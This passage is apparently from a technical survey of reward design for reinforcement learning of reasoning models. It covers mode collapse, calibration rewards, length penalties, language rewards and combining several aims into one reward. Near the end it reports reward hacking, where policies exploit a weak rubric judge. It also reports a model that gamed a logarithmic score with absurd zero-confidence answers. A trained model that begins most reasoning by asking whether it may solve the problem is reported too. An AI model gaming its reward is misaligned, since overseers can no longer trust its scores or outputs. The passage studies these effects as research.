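then e^(R/β) equals target(y) / π_ref(y), and multiplying by π_ref(y) gives the target exactly. Any distribution over completions that the starting model can write is therefore the only best policy for some reward on single completions. (A completion with a target probability of zero would need an infinitely negative reward, though a very low one comes close.) Suppose the starting model writes one bakery name ten times as often as another, and β is 0.1. The two names become equally probable if the rarer one earns 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, more than the common one.

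This answers the objection in principle, but the reward now depends on the starting model and β as well as on how good each name is. The developer has to change the reward whenever the starting model or β changes, and she has to know the starting probability of whatever she wants to equalise. That probability is easy to find for a fixed string but hard to find for an idea that a model can express in thousands of ways. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the penalty, so they can't use this solution.

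The scores must be very accurate too. An earlier paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), calculates what happens at a β of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used. If two completions start out equally probable and one earns 0.1 more reward, the best policy produces it more than 10⁴³ times as often. The other completion's probability stays above zero, but in practice it will never appear. Even a grading error of 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

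Some researchers blame the direction of the penalty. The usual version averages over the policy's completions, while the reverse averages over the starting model's and so punishes the policy for abandoning them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that variety can still disappear under this reversed penalty. If the best strategy earns at least Δ more than every other and starts with probability s, the others end up with a combined probability of at most

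β · (1 − s) / Δ

With a β of 0.001, a gap of 0.1 and a starting probability of 40%, that is 0.6%.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead defines a target distribution over each group of completions, giving more probability to those with higher rewards, and trains the policy to match it. This differs from reversing the penalty, so the proof about reversed penalties doesn't refute it. But the method can protect only answers that appear in the group.

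### Collapse when the best policy is varied

The best policy under a drift penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting proportions, so lowering the penalty's weight, β, doesn't help a rare right answer catch up with a common one. Lowering β shouldn't eliminate the rare answer either, but in practice training often does.

In their 2025 paper, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model writing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless the starting model's preference for 1 was already extreme, the best policy would still have written 2 noticeably often, so the objective alone can't explain this result.

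They also tested a correction based on the log(target / start) formula, with the target set to equal probability for all good completions. In each batch, it finds the good completion that was most probable under the starting model, and gives every other good completion a bonus of β times the difference between their log-probabilities under that model. With this change, many runs learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often.

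The benefit was less clear on creative questions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training and 3.96 after GRPO. With the correction it produced 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the penalty. On a measure of differences in meaning, the corrected model did no better than the GRPO model. One possible reason is that the bonus rewards any improbable text, including an ordinary idea in odd wording.

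Dymetman suggests that a policy may also collapse because it can't represent the varied solution. In a toy example, a policy writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and is right if the first and last match. It chooses the last digit based only on the second, so it can't reproduce the starting model's mixture of nine right answers. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β was 0.1.

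The policy's limits explain why six of the right answers nearly disappeared, but not why 111 and 222 did. This policy could write 000, 111 and 222 without error by copying the previous digit, and the drift penalty favours that over writing only 000. The training algorithm failed to find this better solution. Dymetman also reports collapse at low values of β even when the policy could represent the ideal mixture. This fits Sinha and colleagues' account, in which an answer with an early lead keeps gaining even though a penalty makes a varied policy the best one.

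### Properties that the text does not contain

Suppose a model grades essays, and a particular essay could fairly get either a B or a B+. The developer wants the grade to be the same whatever name is on the essay. The grade and comments can't show whether the model would have responded differently to another name. Two models can write the same response to this prompt but different responses when the name is changed. Any reward computed only from the prompt and the response must score them equally on this prompt.

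The training software could run the model again with a different name and compare the grades, as it could with the two phrasings of a question, but this tests only the changes that somebody thinks to try. Skalse and Abate prove related results about what the environment would have allowed an agent to do, but the question here is what the policy would do.

The problem is smaller when a question has a single right answer. If a model gives that answer whatever the user suggests, its answer doesn't depend on the suggestion, so a developer can reward right answers across prompts with many different suggestions. She needs comparisons mainly when several responses would be acceptable.

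The text also doesn't show whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model might write "33 × 51 = 1,683" because it multiplied to get the result, or it might have recalled 1,683 from memory and written a derivation to fit. A grader that reads only the text can't distinguish these cases, even if it checks every step perfectly.

A researcher could test whether the model uses the count by changing 33 to 34 in the unfinished text and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes, the model was probably using the count. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the count, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. A scalar reward could include the result of this test, so the difficulty is in what the grader can observe. Adding more scores based on the same text wouldn't remove it. A reward for the reasoning acts directly only on what the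 model writes, so penalising reasoning text may change the text without changing the model's behaviour.

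## Whether guessing and overlong reasoning are faults of the chosen reward

Reasoning models often present guesses as certainties, keep writing long after they have found the answer, and switch languages partway through. A grader can respond to these bad habits because they are visible in the text. Researchers have traced all three to rewards that depend only on the final answer. If the researchers are right, a developer could fix the habits by changing the reward formula, without needing a vector of rewards or written feedback.

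### Guessing and stated confidence

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly. Under a right/wrong reward, a guess receives 0.05 on average and "I don't know" receives 0, so guessing always has the higher expected reward. A guess also receives the same reward whether the model expresses certainty or doubt, so the reward does not encourage the model to be candid about its uncertainty.

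One fix is to reward the model for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.5, the model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. This teaches it to judge whether that chance is above or below 50%, but not to estimate it more precisely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model that learns to abstain on hard problems may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them.

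Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

At a stated confidence of 0.6, a right answer earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward simplifies to

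E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². When p is 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The subtracted term is zero only when q equals p, and p² grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

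RLCR doesn't stop the model from guessing. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, given with 5% confidence, still earns slightly more than zero on average. The reward only discourages the model from giving guesses with high confidence, so users can decide how much confidence they require.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The squared error in RLCR is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The logarithmic score is also proper. It would add log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. For any given answer, honesty is still the best policy. But the average reward for an honest model is now

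p + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

which can be negative:

| Chance of being right | Average reward with squared error | Average reward with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A model can always earn 0 by writing an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic score, this beats an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of success. Making a right answer worth 5 instead of 1 lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite value removes the problem, because the logarithmic penalty for being right at low confidence has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids the problem if, at every confidence, the penalty for being right exceeds the penalty for being wrong by no more than a right answer is worth. The squared error meets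 this condition when a right answer is worth 1, because the difference at confidence q is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1.

One experiment tested this with a lottery that had five possible outcomes. The model saw up to five draws and predicted the next one, and the prompt allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic score answered −1 nearly every time, so it had almost perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. The model trained with the squared error reached 34.4% accuracy.

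The logarithmic score did much less damage on ordinary questions than in the lottery, with 59.5% accuracy compared with 62.1% for the squared error. One possible reason is that training had few nonsense answers with zero confidence to reinforce, because a model that has learned to try rarely writes them unless the prompt suggests it, as in the lottery.

### How far calibration improved

The ordinary questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which the answer depends on facts from more than one paragraph. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of their training questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were:

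| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are what the model would get by claiming certainty every time, since it was wrong on 37% and 46% of the questions. But unlike the RLCR model, it had not been trained to state its confidence. The researchers only added a sentence to its output asking for a number, so the comparison partly reflects that difference in training. Pairing the model with a separate one, trained to predict whether each answer was right, gives a stronger baseline. RLCR did slightly better than this pair without needing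 a second large model.

A model can also have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% would have a calibration error of about zero and a mean squared error of 0.235. RLCR's mean squared error on HotpotQA was 0.21, so the variation in its confidence between questions was useful, but only modestly. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

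The gain also depended on the model and the subject. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2, error fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but with the newer Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Training the original model on mathematics reduced its error on math problems from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar datasets, models trained with RLCR still sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

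Overconfident guessing is therefore largely a fault of the chosen reward. A program can use the same answer key to compute a single reward that favours honesty. The errors that remain on unfamiliar questions are a failure to generalise, since this reward favours honesty there too.

### How much reasoning a model needs

The evidence on length is harder to interpret. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three attempts at each. They divided every correct chain of thought into steps, cut it off after each step in turn, and made the model answer immediately. If the model first answers correctly after step 5 of a 20-step chain, they count the remaining 15 steps, or 75% of the chain, as redundant.

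Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the model and the dataset. In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the correct chains. In one problem, the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b, and the task is to find a + b. DeepSeek-R1's first step was enough to reach the answer, 0, but the model wrote 85 more steps, in which it derived the result again and considered which base the logarithm had. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, redundancy was lower but still between 46% and 85%.

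These figures probably overstate the waste. The test never elicits an answer before the first step, so a model that could have answered immediately appears to have needed one step and wasted the rest. The test also counts a check as redundant if the answer was already right, although that may not have been clear before the check. When Zhai and colleagues gave the shortened chains to a different model, GPT-4o mini, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. They also found that stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number removed 68% of the words but cut accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%. Much of the text may therefore be unnecessary but hard to identify as such in advance.

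### The theorem about endless reasoning

Zhai and colleagues also argue that rewards that ignore length inevitably lead to overlong reasoning. In their model, a problem requires K successful steps. At each point the policy can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability p, write filler, or stop. It earns 1 if it has K successes when it stops and 0 otherwise. Their theorem is that no policy with a finite expected stopping time is optimal. In their proof, they change any such policy so that it keeps trying until it has K successes. The new policy always succeeds, while the original, they say, sometimes fails.

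However, the new policy can stop as soon as it has its K successes. If K is 3 and p is 0.5, that takes six attempts on average, and the policy earns the full reward every time. It is therefore optimal and has a finite expected stopping time, which contradicts the theorem.

The theorem does hold if the policy can't tell whether its attempts have succeeded, because another attempt then always raises its chance of success, but the increase soon becomes tiny. If one success is enough and each attempt has a probability p = 0.5 of succeeding, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time, and an eleventh adds only 0.05 percentage points.

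If a model can detect when it has finished, it gets the same reward whether it stops at once or writes 85 more steps, so the starting model and the training algorithm determine which it does. If it is uncertain whether it has finished, continuing may increase its expected reward. Neither case shows that endless reasoning is the only optimal behaviour under a reward that ignores length.

### Reasoning past the right answer

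The theorem also assumes that further steps never undo a success. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in 93% of attempts of moderate length but only 44% of the longest tenth. That alone doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing earlier and later points in the same chain of thought. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model Qwen3 finished with the right answer 55.8% of the time. Stopping each attempt at the first point where the model would have answered correctly raised accuracy to 77.9%. The difference of 22.1 percentage points is the share of questions that the model could have answered correctly earlier but finished with a wrong answer.

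The researchers needed the answer key to find these stopping points, so some of the early successes may have been lucky. Four independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 68% of the time. But luck is a poor explanation for the results on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Qwen3 lost a right answer on 33.3% of those questions, although AIME has only 30 problems a year. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost right answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, which is the opposite of what lucky guessing would produce.

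A reward for the final answer already penalises extra reasoning if that reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model has reached the right answer, and each unnecessary step after that has a 1% chance of making it wrong. After 50 such steps the answer is still right only 61% of the time, so stopping at once gets a reward of 1 and continuing gets 0.61 on average. The reward ranks these two policies correctly, so the problem is that training has not taught the model when to stop. A single grade for the whole text gives little information about where it should have ended.

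Simple stopping rules don't supply that information either. Caldarella and colleagues stopped models once their answer had stayed the same for two consecutive steps. This cut average length by about 70%, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the models abandoned right answers more often than before.

### A bias in the update rule

Some growth in length may come from the training objective rather than the reward. The usual GRPO objective, as given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), divides each completion's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong completions both have an advantage of −0.58. If one has 200 tokens and the other has 2,000, each token's share is −0.0029 in the first and −0.00029 in the second. Because the longer completion is corrected less per token, wrong answers can grow longer during training even though they all earn 0. Among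 right answers, shorter solutions get the stronger reinforcement per token.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the division by response length and by the group's standard deviation, but keeps the same reward and the same best policy. A rise in length during ordinary GRPO training is therefore weak evidence against the reward unless the researchers have ruled out the bias from dividing by length.

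### Why a length penalty can reduce accuracy

The obvious way to discourage long answers is to penalize each token. In the simplest version, a right answer of L tokens earns a reward of 1 − γL and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose γ is 0.0001. A method that takes 500 tokens and is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 on average. One that takes 4,000 tokens and is always right earns 0.60. The penalty favors the less accurate method, so γ is too high if the developer didn't intend that trade.

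Peng and colleagues blame two further problems. If ρ is the share of right answers in the group and L̄ is their average length, the advantage of a right answer before any division by the standard deviation is

(1 − ρ) − γ · (L − ρ · L̄)

Comparing L with L̄ would be fairer, but because wrong answers contribute zeros, the penalty compares L with ρ · L̄. Suppose two of eight completions are right and both have 4,000 tokens. The penalty cuts each one's advantage from 0.75 to 0.45, even though they are equally long. Peng and colleagues also argue that a fixed γ is too harsh on hard problems, which need long solutions, and too lenient on easy ones.

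Their own results don't fit this account well. Adding a simple penalty to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training reduced accuracy by 1.7 points on AIME 2025 (from 25.0% to 23.3%), but by 9 points on the much easier GSM8K (from 85.1% to 76.1%). A second model showed the same pattern. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, also removes the first problem in the example, because two rewards of 0.6 and six of 0 give the same advantages as two of 1 and six of 0.

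GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the losses on easy problems. Suppose all eight completions are right, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 1,010. Their rewards are 0.900 and 0.899. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. A smaller γ doesn't help, because it shrinks both the standard deviation and the difference in rewards by the same factor. The model is therefore pushed to shorten its answers as strongly as it would be pushed to correct them, until it begins to make mistakes. On GSM8K, its average length fell from 1,921 tokens to 421.

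Length penalties can also remove nearly all of a model's reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes "length collapse", in which the reward keeps rising during training while the model's output shrinks to little more than an answer. A model trained with one popular length-based reward scored 63.4% on MATH-500, compared with 78.2% after ordinary GRPO.

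### Penalties that adapt to the problem

Peng and colleagues propose a repair that grades correctness and length separately before combining them. It compares the length of each right answer only with the lengths of other right answers, then multiplies the result by the share of the group that was right. If only one completion in eight is right, length has no effect because there is no other right answer to compare it with. Length has its full weight, which is capped by a fixed setting, when all eight are right. Compared with training without a length penalty, average length over four mathematics benchmarks fell from 6,061 tokens to 4,908, and accuracy changed little, from 68.1% to 68.5%.

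Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, instead estimate the best length for each problem. They assume that the lengths of all completions follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of right answers follow one with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If σ₁ is larger than σ₂, the length with the highest chance of success is

(σ₁² · μ₂ − σ₂² · μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

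Suppose completions average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and right answers average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The best length is then about 3,667 tokens. The training software penalises only right answers longer than this, using the largest penalty that leaves every right answer with an advantage of at least zero. When the whole group is right, that penalty is zero, so differences in length aren't exaggerated.

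Hu and colleagues call their bell-curve assumption highly idealised, and each estimate comes from only eight completions. Even so, their method reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length from 9,980 tokens to 5,169 and raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 61.9%. With a fixed penalty weight, accuracy fell to 57.5%, but answers also became shorter, at 3,644 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be more accurate at the same length.

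Counting tokens can't distinguish padding from a useful check. Wang and colleagues therefore train a reward model to judge how concise a solution is, and its score increases the reward only if the answer is right. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy was a relative 8.1% higher than with ordinary GRPO, and answers were 19.9% shorter. The drawback is that the policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward model.

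All three repairs still give the policy a single number for each completion. In the methods of Peng et al. and Hu et al., that number depends on the other completions in the group, because how much reasoning is too much depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Better rewards can therefore reduce overlong reasoning, but the developer must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

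### The language of reasoning

DeepSeek used a language reward for R1 to show that a single number can also reduce language mixing, though performance fell slightly. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) reports that Mistral's Magistral and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also use rewards for keeping to one language.

Training a model to reason in a language it rarely uses is harder. Jinnai fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on some Japanese reasoning and then rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 chains of thought contained any Japanese, and those were responses to prompts that asked for it. A version of the same model with extra pretraining on Japanese text switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. The reward was adequate in both cases, but the first model almost never produced Japanese reasoning that the reward could reinforce.

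The successful model did about as well as English-reasoning models on most English-language tests but worse on several Japanese ones. It also scored 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, compared with 97.9% for the model it started from. Jinnai suggests that the heavy emphasis on mathematics and code in training may be responsible, so reasoning in Japanese did not necessarily cause the loss.

The training also led the model to begin 84.8% of its chains of thought with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai suspects the cause was a rule that withheld reward from reasoning shorter than ten tokens, since a stock question is an easy way to reach that length. But almost any real attempt at a problem would also be long enough, and Jinnai didn't test the explanation by removing the rule.

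Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, studied four European languages. They first fine-tuned two models on about 2.5 million translated examples per language, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined correctness, language and format with a penalty for repetition. Both models had reasoned entirely in English before, and both ended up reasoning entirely in the target language. Their average scores on six benchmarks in that language were:

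| Language | SmolLM3-3B at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | OpenThinker3-7B at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 |

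Fine-tuning on translated examples caused the damage, and reinforcement learning repaired some or all of it while the language score kept the models in the target language. The final models matched or beat the originals in German and Italian but stayed about 3 to 12 points behind in Spanish and French. Gurgurov and colleagues say that training recovered most of the loss in Spanish and French, but in their figures only OpenThinker3-7B in French did so, regaining 13.3 of 22.5 points.

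Changing language may reduce performance more than the table suggests, because the original models had no comparable extra training in English. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on the English version of the examples raised its average score on English benchmarks from 74.3 to 77.0.

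## Whether several aims can be combined in one number

A developer who wants solutions to be both correct and clear must decide how to combine the two scores. Suppose three completions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on correctness and clarity. As with the cleaning robot's three policies, no weighted sum ranks the balanced completion highest, but a reward equal to the lower of the two scores does. This reward is still one number per completion, so GRPO can use it like any other.

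The problem that Vamplew and colleagues raise comes from the weighted sum, and a different formula can avoid it. When everything the developer cares about appears in one completion, she can combine the scores with any formula. The theorem that requires a weighted sum applies to goals that rank policies by their average scores.

"Be correct at least 95% of the time, then be as brief as possible" is a goal of that kind. How much a wrong answer matters depends on how often the model is wrong elsewhere, and a grader can't tell that from one completion. Like the limit on average length, this goal violates independence, so basing the reward on the whole text doesn't help.

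Suppose a model has two ways of solving a set of problems. The quick method takes 200 tokens and is right 90% of the time, and the careful method takes 1,000 tokens and is always right. Under the 95% rule, the best policy uses each method half the time, which gives 95% accuracy at an average of 600 tokens. The developer might try to produce this policy with the reward

λ · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − length / 1,000

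The quick method then earns 0.9λ − 0.2 on average, and the careful method earns λ − 1. The best policy always uses the quick method if λ is below 8 and the careful one if λ is above 8. At exactly 8, every mixture of the two earns the same, so the policy she wants is optimal, but the reward does not favor it over any other mixture.

### A price that changes during training

The developer can get closer to her goal by adjusting λ as training proceeds. In this role λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it acts as a price on missing the target. After each batch of completions, the software updates it:

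λ ← max(0, λ + η · (0.95 − share correct))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 1 and 91% of the batch is correct, λ rises by 0.04. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm of this form built on GRPO, with a separate multiplier for each score that must reach a minimum average.

In the two-method example, λ rises until the careful method earns the higher reward, accuracy then overshoots 95%, and λ falls again. The policy may swing between the two methods. This matters less with real training sets, because care improves accuracy more on some problems than on others. Each problem then has its own value of λ at which the two methods earn equal reward, so a small change in λ switches the method on only a few problems.

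At every step the policy still receives one number per completion. The average enters through λ, which depends on the policy's past performance. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the same idea to agents with spending limits, with a separate multiplier for each budget size. If a multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the agent overspends at exactly the permitted rate. The derivation leaves out GRPO's divisions by standard deviation and length, which would change the gradient.

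Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used a multiplier to keep the average length of a completion within a budget of B tokens. A completion with L tokens and a task reward of R earns

R − λ · max((L − B) / B, 0)

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a completion of 3,000 tokens loses λ/2. An earlier version also rewarded completions for being under the budget, and the model's answers became extremely short. The researchers also capped λ at B / (maximum length − B), where B is the budget. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the cap is 1, so a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one.

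Across four mathematics benchmarks, this method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary GRPO reached 48.4% with 3,484 tokens. The average length on the tests exceeded the 2,000-token budget because the multiplier responds only to training problems. The researchers also prove a limit on how much reward their penalty formula can sacrifice, but with these settings the limit is 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

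### Weights and gates

A weighted sum is simpler, but its weights can have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Overlong answers became clearly more common on AIME only when they cut the weight to a quarter.

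A difference in difficulty can explain this. Suppose a long answer to a hard problem has a 10% chance of being correct and a short one has a 5% chance. If a correct answer gets 1 point and a short answer gets 0.5, the long answer averages 0.10 points and the short one averages 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The short answer does better because its length points are certain, while correctness is unlikely either way. The weight on length would have to fall below 0.05 for the long answer to average more.

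A gate solves this by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. The short answer then earns 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, which is less than the long one earns. The original model scored 55.4% on AIME. Training with the researchers' own method, described below, lowered accuracy to 53.1% without the gate and raised it to 57.7% with the gate. The share of overlong answers fell from 85.6% before training to 0.2% without the gate and 12.3% with it.

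Multiplying several aims into one reward can leave a model with too little to learn from. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that plans a car's route from images and text. The benchmark's score multiplies several safety checks together, so one violation reduces the whole score to 0. When the researchers used that score as the reward, the model's average on real scenes fell from 0.651 to 0.612, even though the model was tested on the same score. When they instead used multipliers to aim for 99% compliance with each of three checks, the average rose to 0.774.

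### Priority rules

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, and tries to put scientific quality ahead of presentation. A judge checks each idea against nine criteria. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a method that can test the hypothesis, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine.

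This formula doesn't enforce the intended priority. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items earns 7, while one that meets all five primary items earns 5. Worse, improving the first idea to meet a fourth primary item lowers its reward from 7 to 4.

Giving five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would work better. The two ideas would then earn 19 and 25, and no number of secondary items could outweigh a primary one. This weighted sum can express strict priority because a single completion contains a whole number of items. It still can't guarantee priority on average, because two policies' averages can differ by less than one item.

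After one round of revision with the judge's comments, 58% of the trained model's ideas met the method criterion and 35% met the risk criterion, compared with 39% and 19% for the untrained model with the same help. Compliance with the length rules fell from 33% to 18%. *EvoIdeator* presents this as the expected result of its priorities, but its main comparisons are with untrained and larger models, so they don't show how a plain sum would have performed.

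### Differences that normalisation erases

Even a well-designed sum can lose information when GRPO turns it into advantages. Suppose each group has two completions, and each completion's total is the sum of two pass/fail rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, which gives the same advantages, so a completion that satisfies both aims is reinforced no more than one that satisfies only one.

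Liu, Dong and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes −1 to one completion and +1 to the other, so the advantages are −2 and +2. In the other group, the two completions tie on one of the rewards, which contributes nothing, so the advantages stay at −1 and +1. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that, in general, adding rewards before normalising gives the same advantages to different trade-offs with the same total.

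On a test of how well models call external software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. It also used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% for GRPO. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would also separate the two groups in the example, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

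On mathematics with a length limit, GDPO beat GRPO on AIME for all three models tested. But without the gate, all three scored slightly or clearly below their own starting points. One possible reason is that separate normalisation magnifies whichever reward varies least. Suppose a group has 16 completions, all but one of them short. Before the final rescaling, the advantages are:

| Completion | Number | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
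|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 | +1.10 | +2.13 |
| Right but too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Wrong and short | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −1.88 |

Summing the rewards gives the same score to a right answer that is too long and a wrong answer that is short. GDPO gives them different scores, but it penalizes the right answer almost four times as heavily as the wrong one, because overlong answers are rare in this group. With the gate, both methods score the right answer higher. Preserving more distinctions therefore helps only if the rewards reflect the distinctions the developer wants.

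Two later papers object that GDPO still adds the rewards together. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls this implicit weighting, and *GD²PO* (2026) points out that a positive advantage on one aim can cancel a negative one on another. *GD²PO* therefore discards completions whose advantages conflict strongly. But cancellation may be the right result when a completion is as far above average on correctness as it is below average on clarity, and the developer cares equally about both.

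Normalisation matters even more when a multiplier changes during training. If the software combines the rewards before normalising them, raising one multiplier changes the shared standard deviation and so the effective weight of every other reward. Girgis and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent was allowed to step on lava in up to 1% of cases. The agent was more cautious than the rule required when they combined the rewards first, but used most of its allowance when they normalised each reward separately. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K to be brief while keeping its answers correct. With separate normalisation, its accuracy was 88.7% rather than 73.1%, but its answers were about twice as long.

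### Rubrics marked by a judge

For open-ended questions, developers increasingly use a rubric to combine aims. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, and a language model judges whether a completion meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, a completion that misses only the important one earns 2.3 / 3, or about 0.77.

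Letting the judge read the rubric and give one overall mark worked better than the weighted sum. Compared with training on a judge's marks without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. In a smaller HealthBench experiment, training with neither a rubric nor a reference answer gave a score of 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, 32.0% with a rubric written without reference answers, and 35.9% with a rubric based on them. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final models in the main HealthBench experiment, which weakens those results.

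Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against GPT-4o-mini and against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

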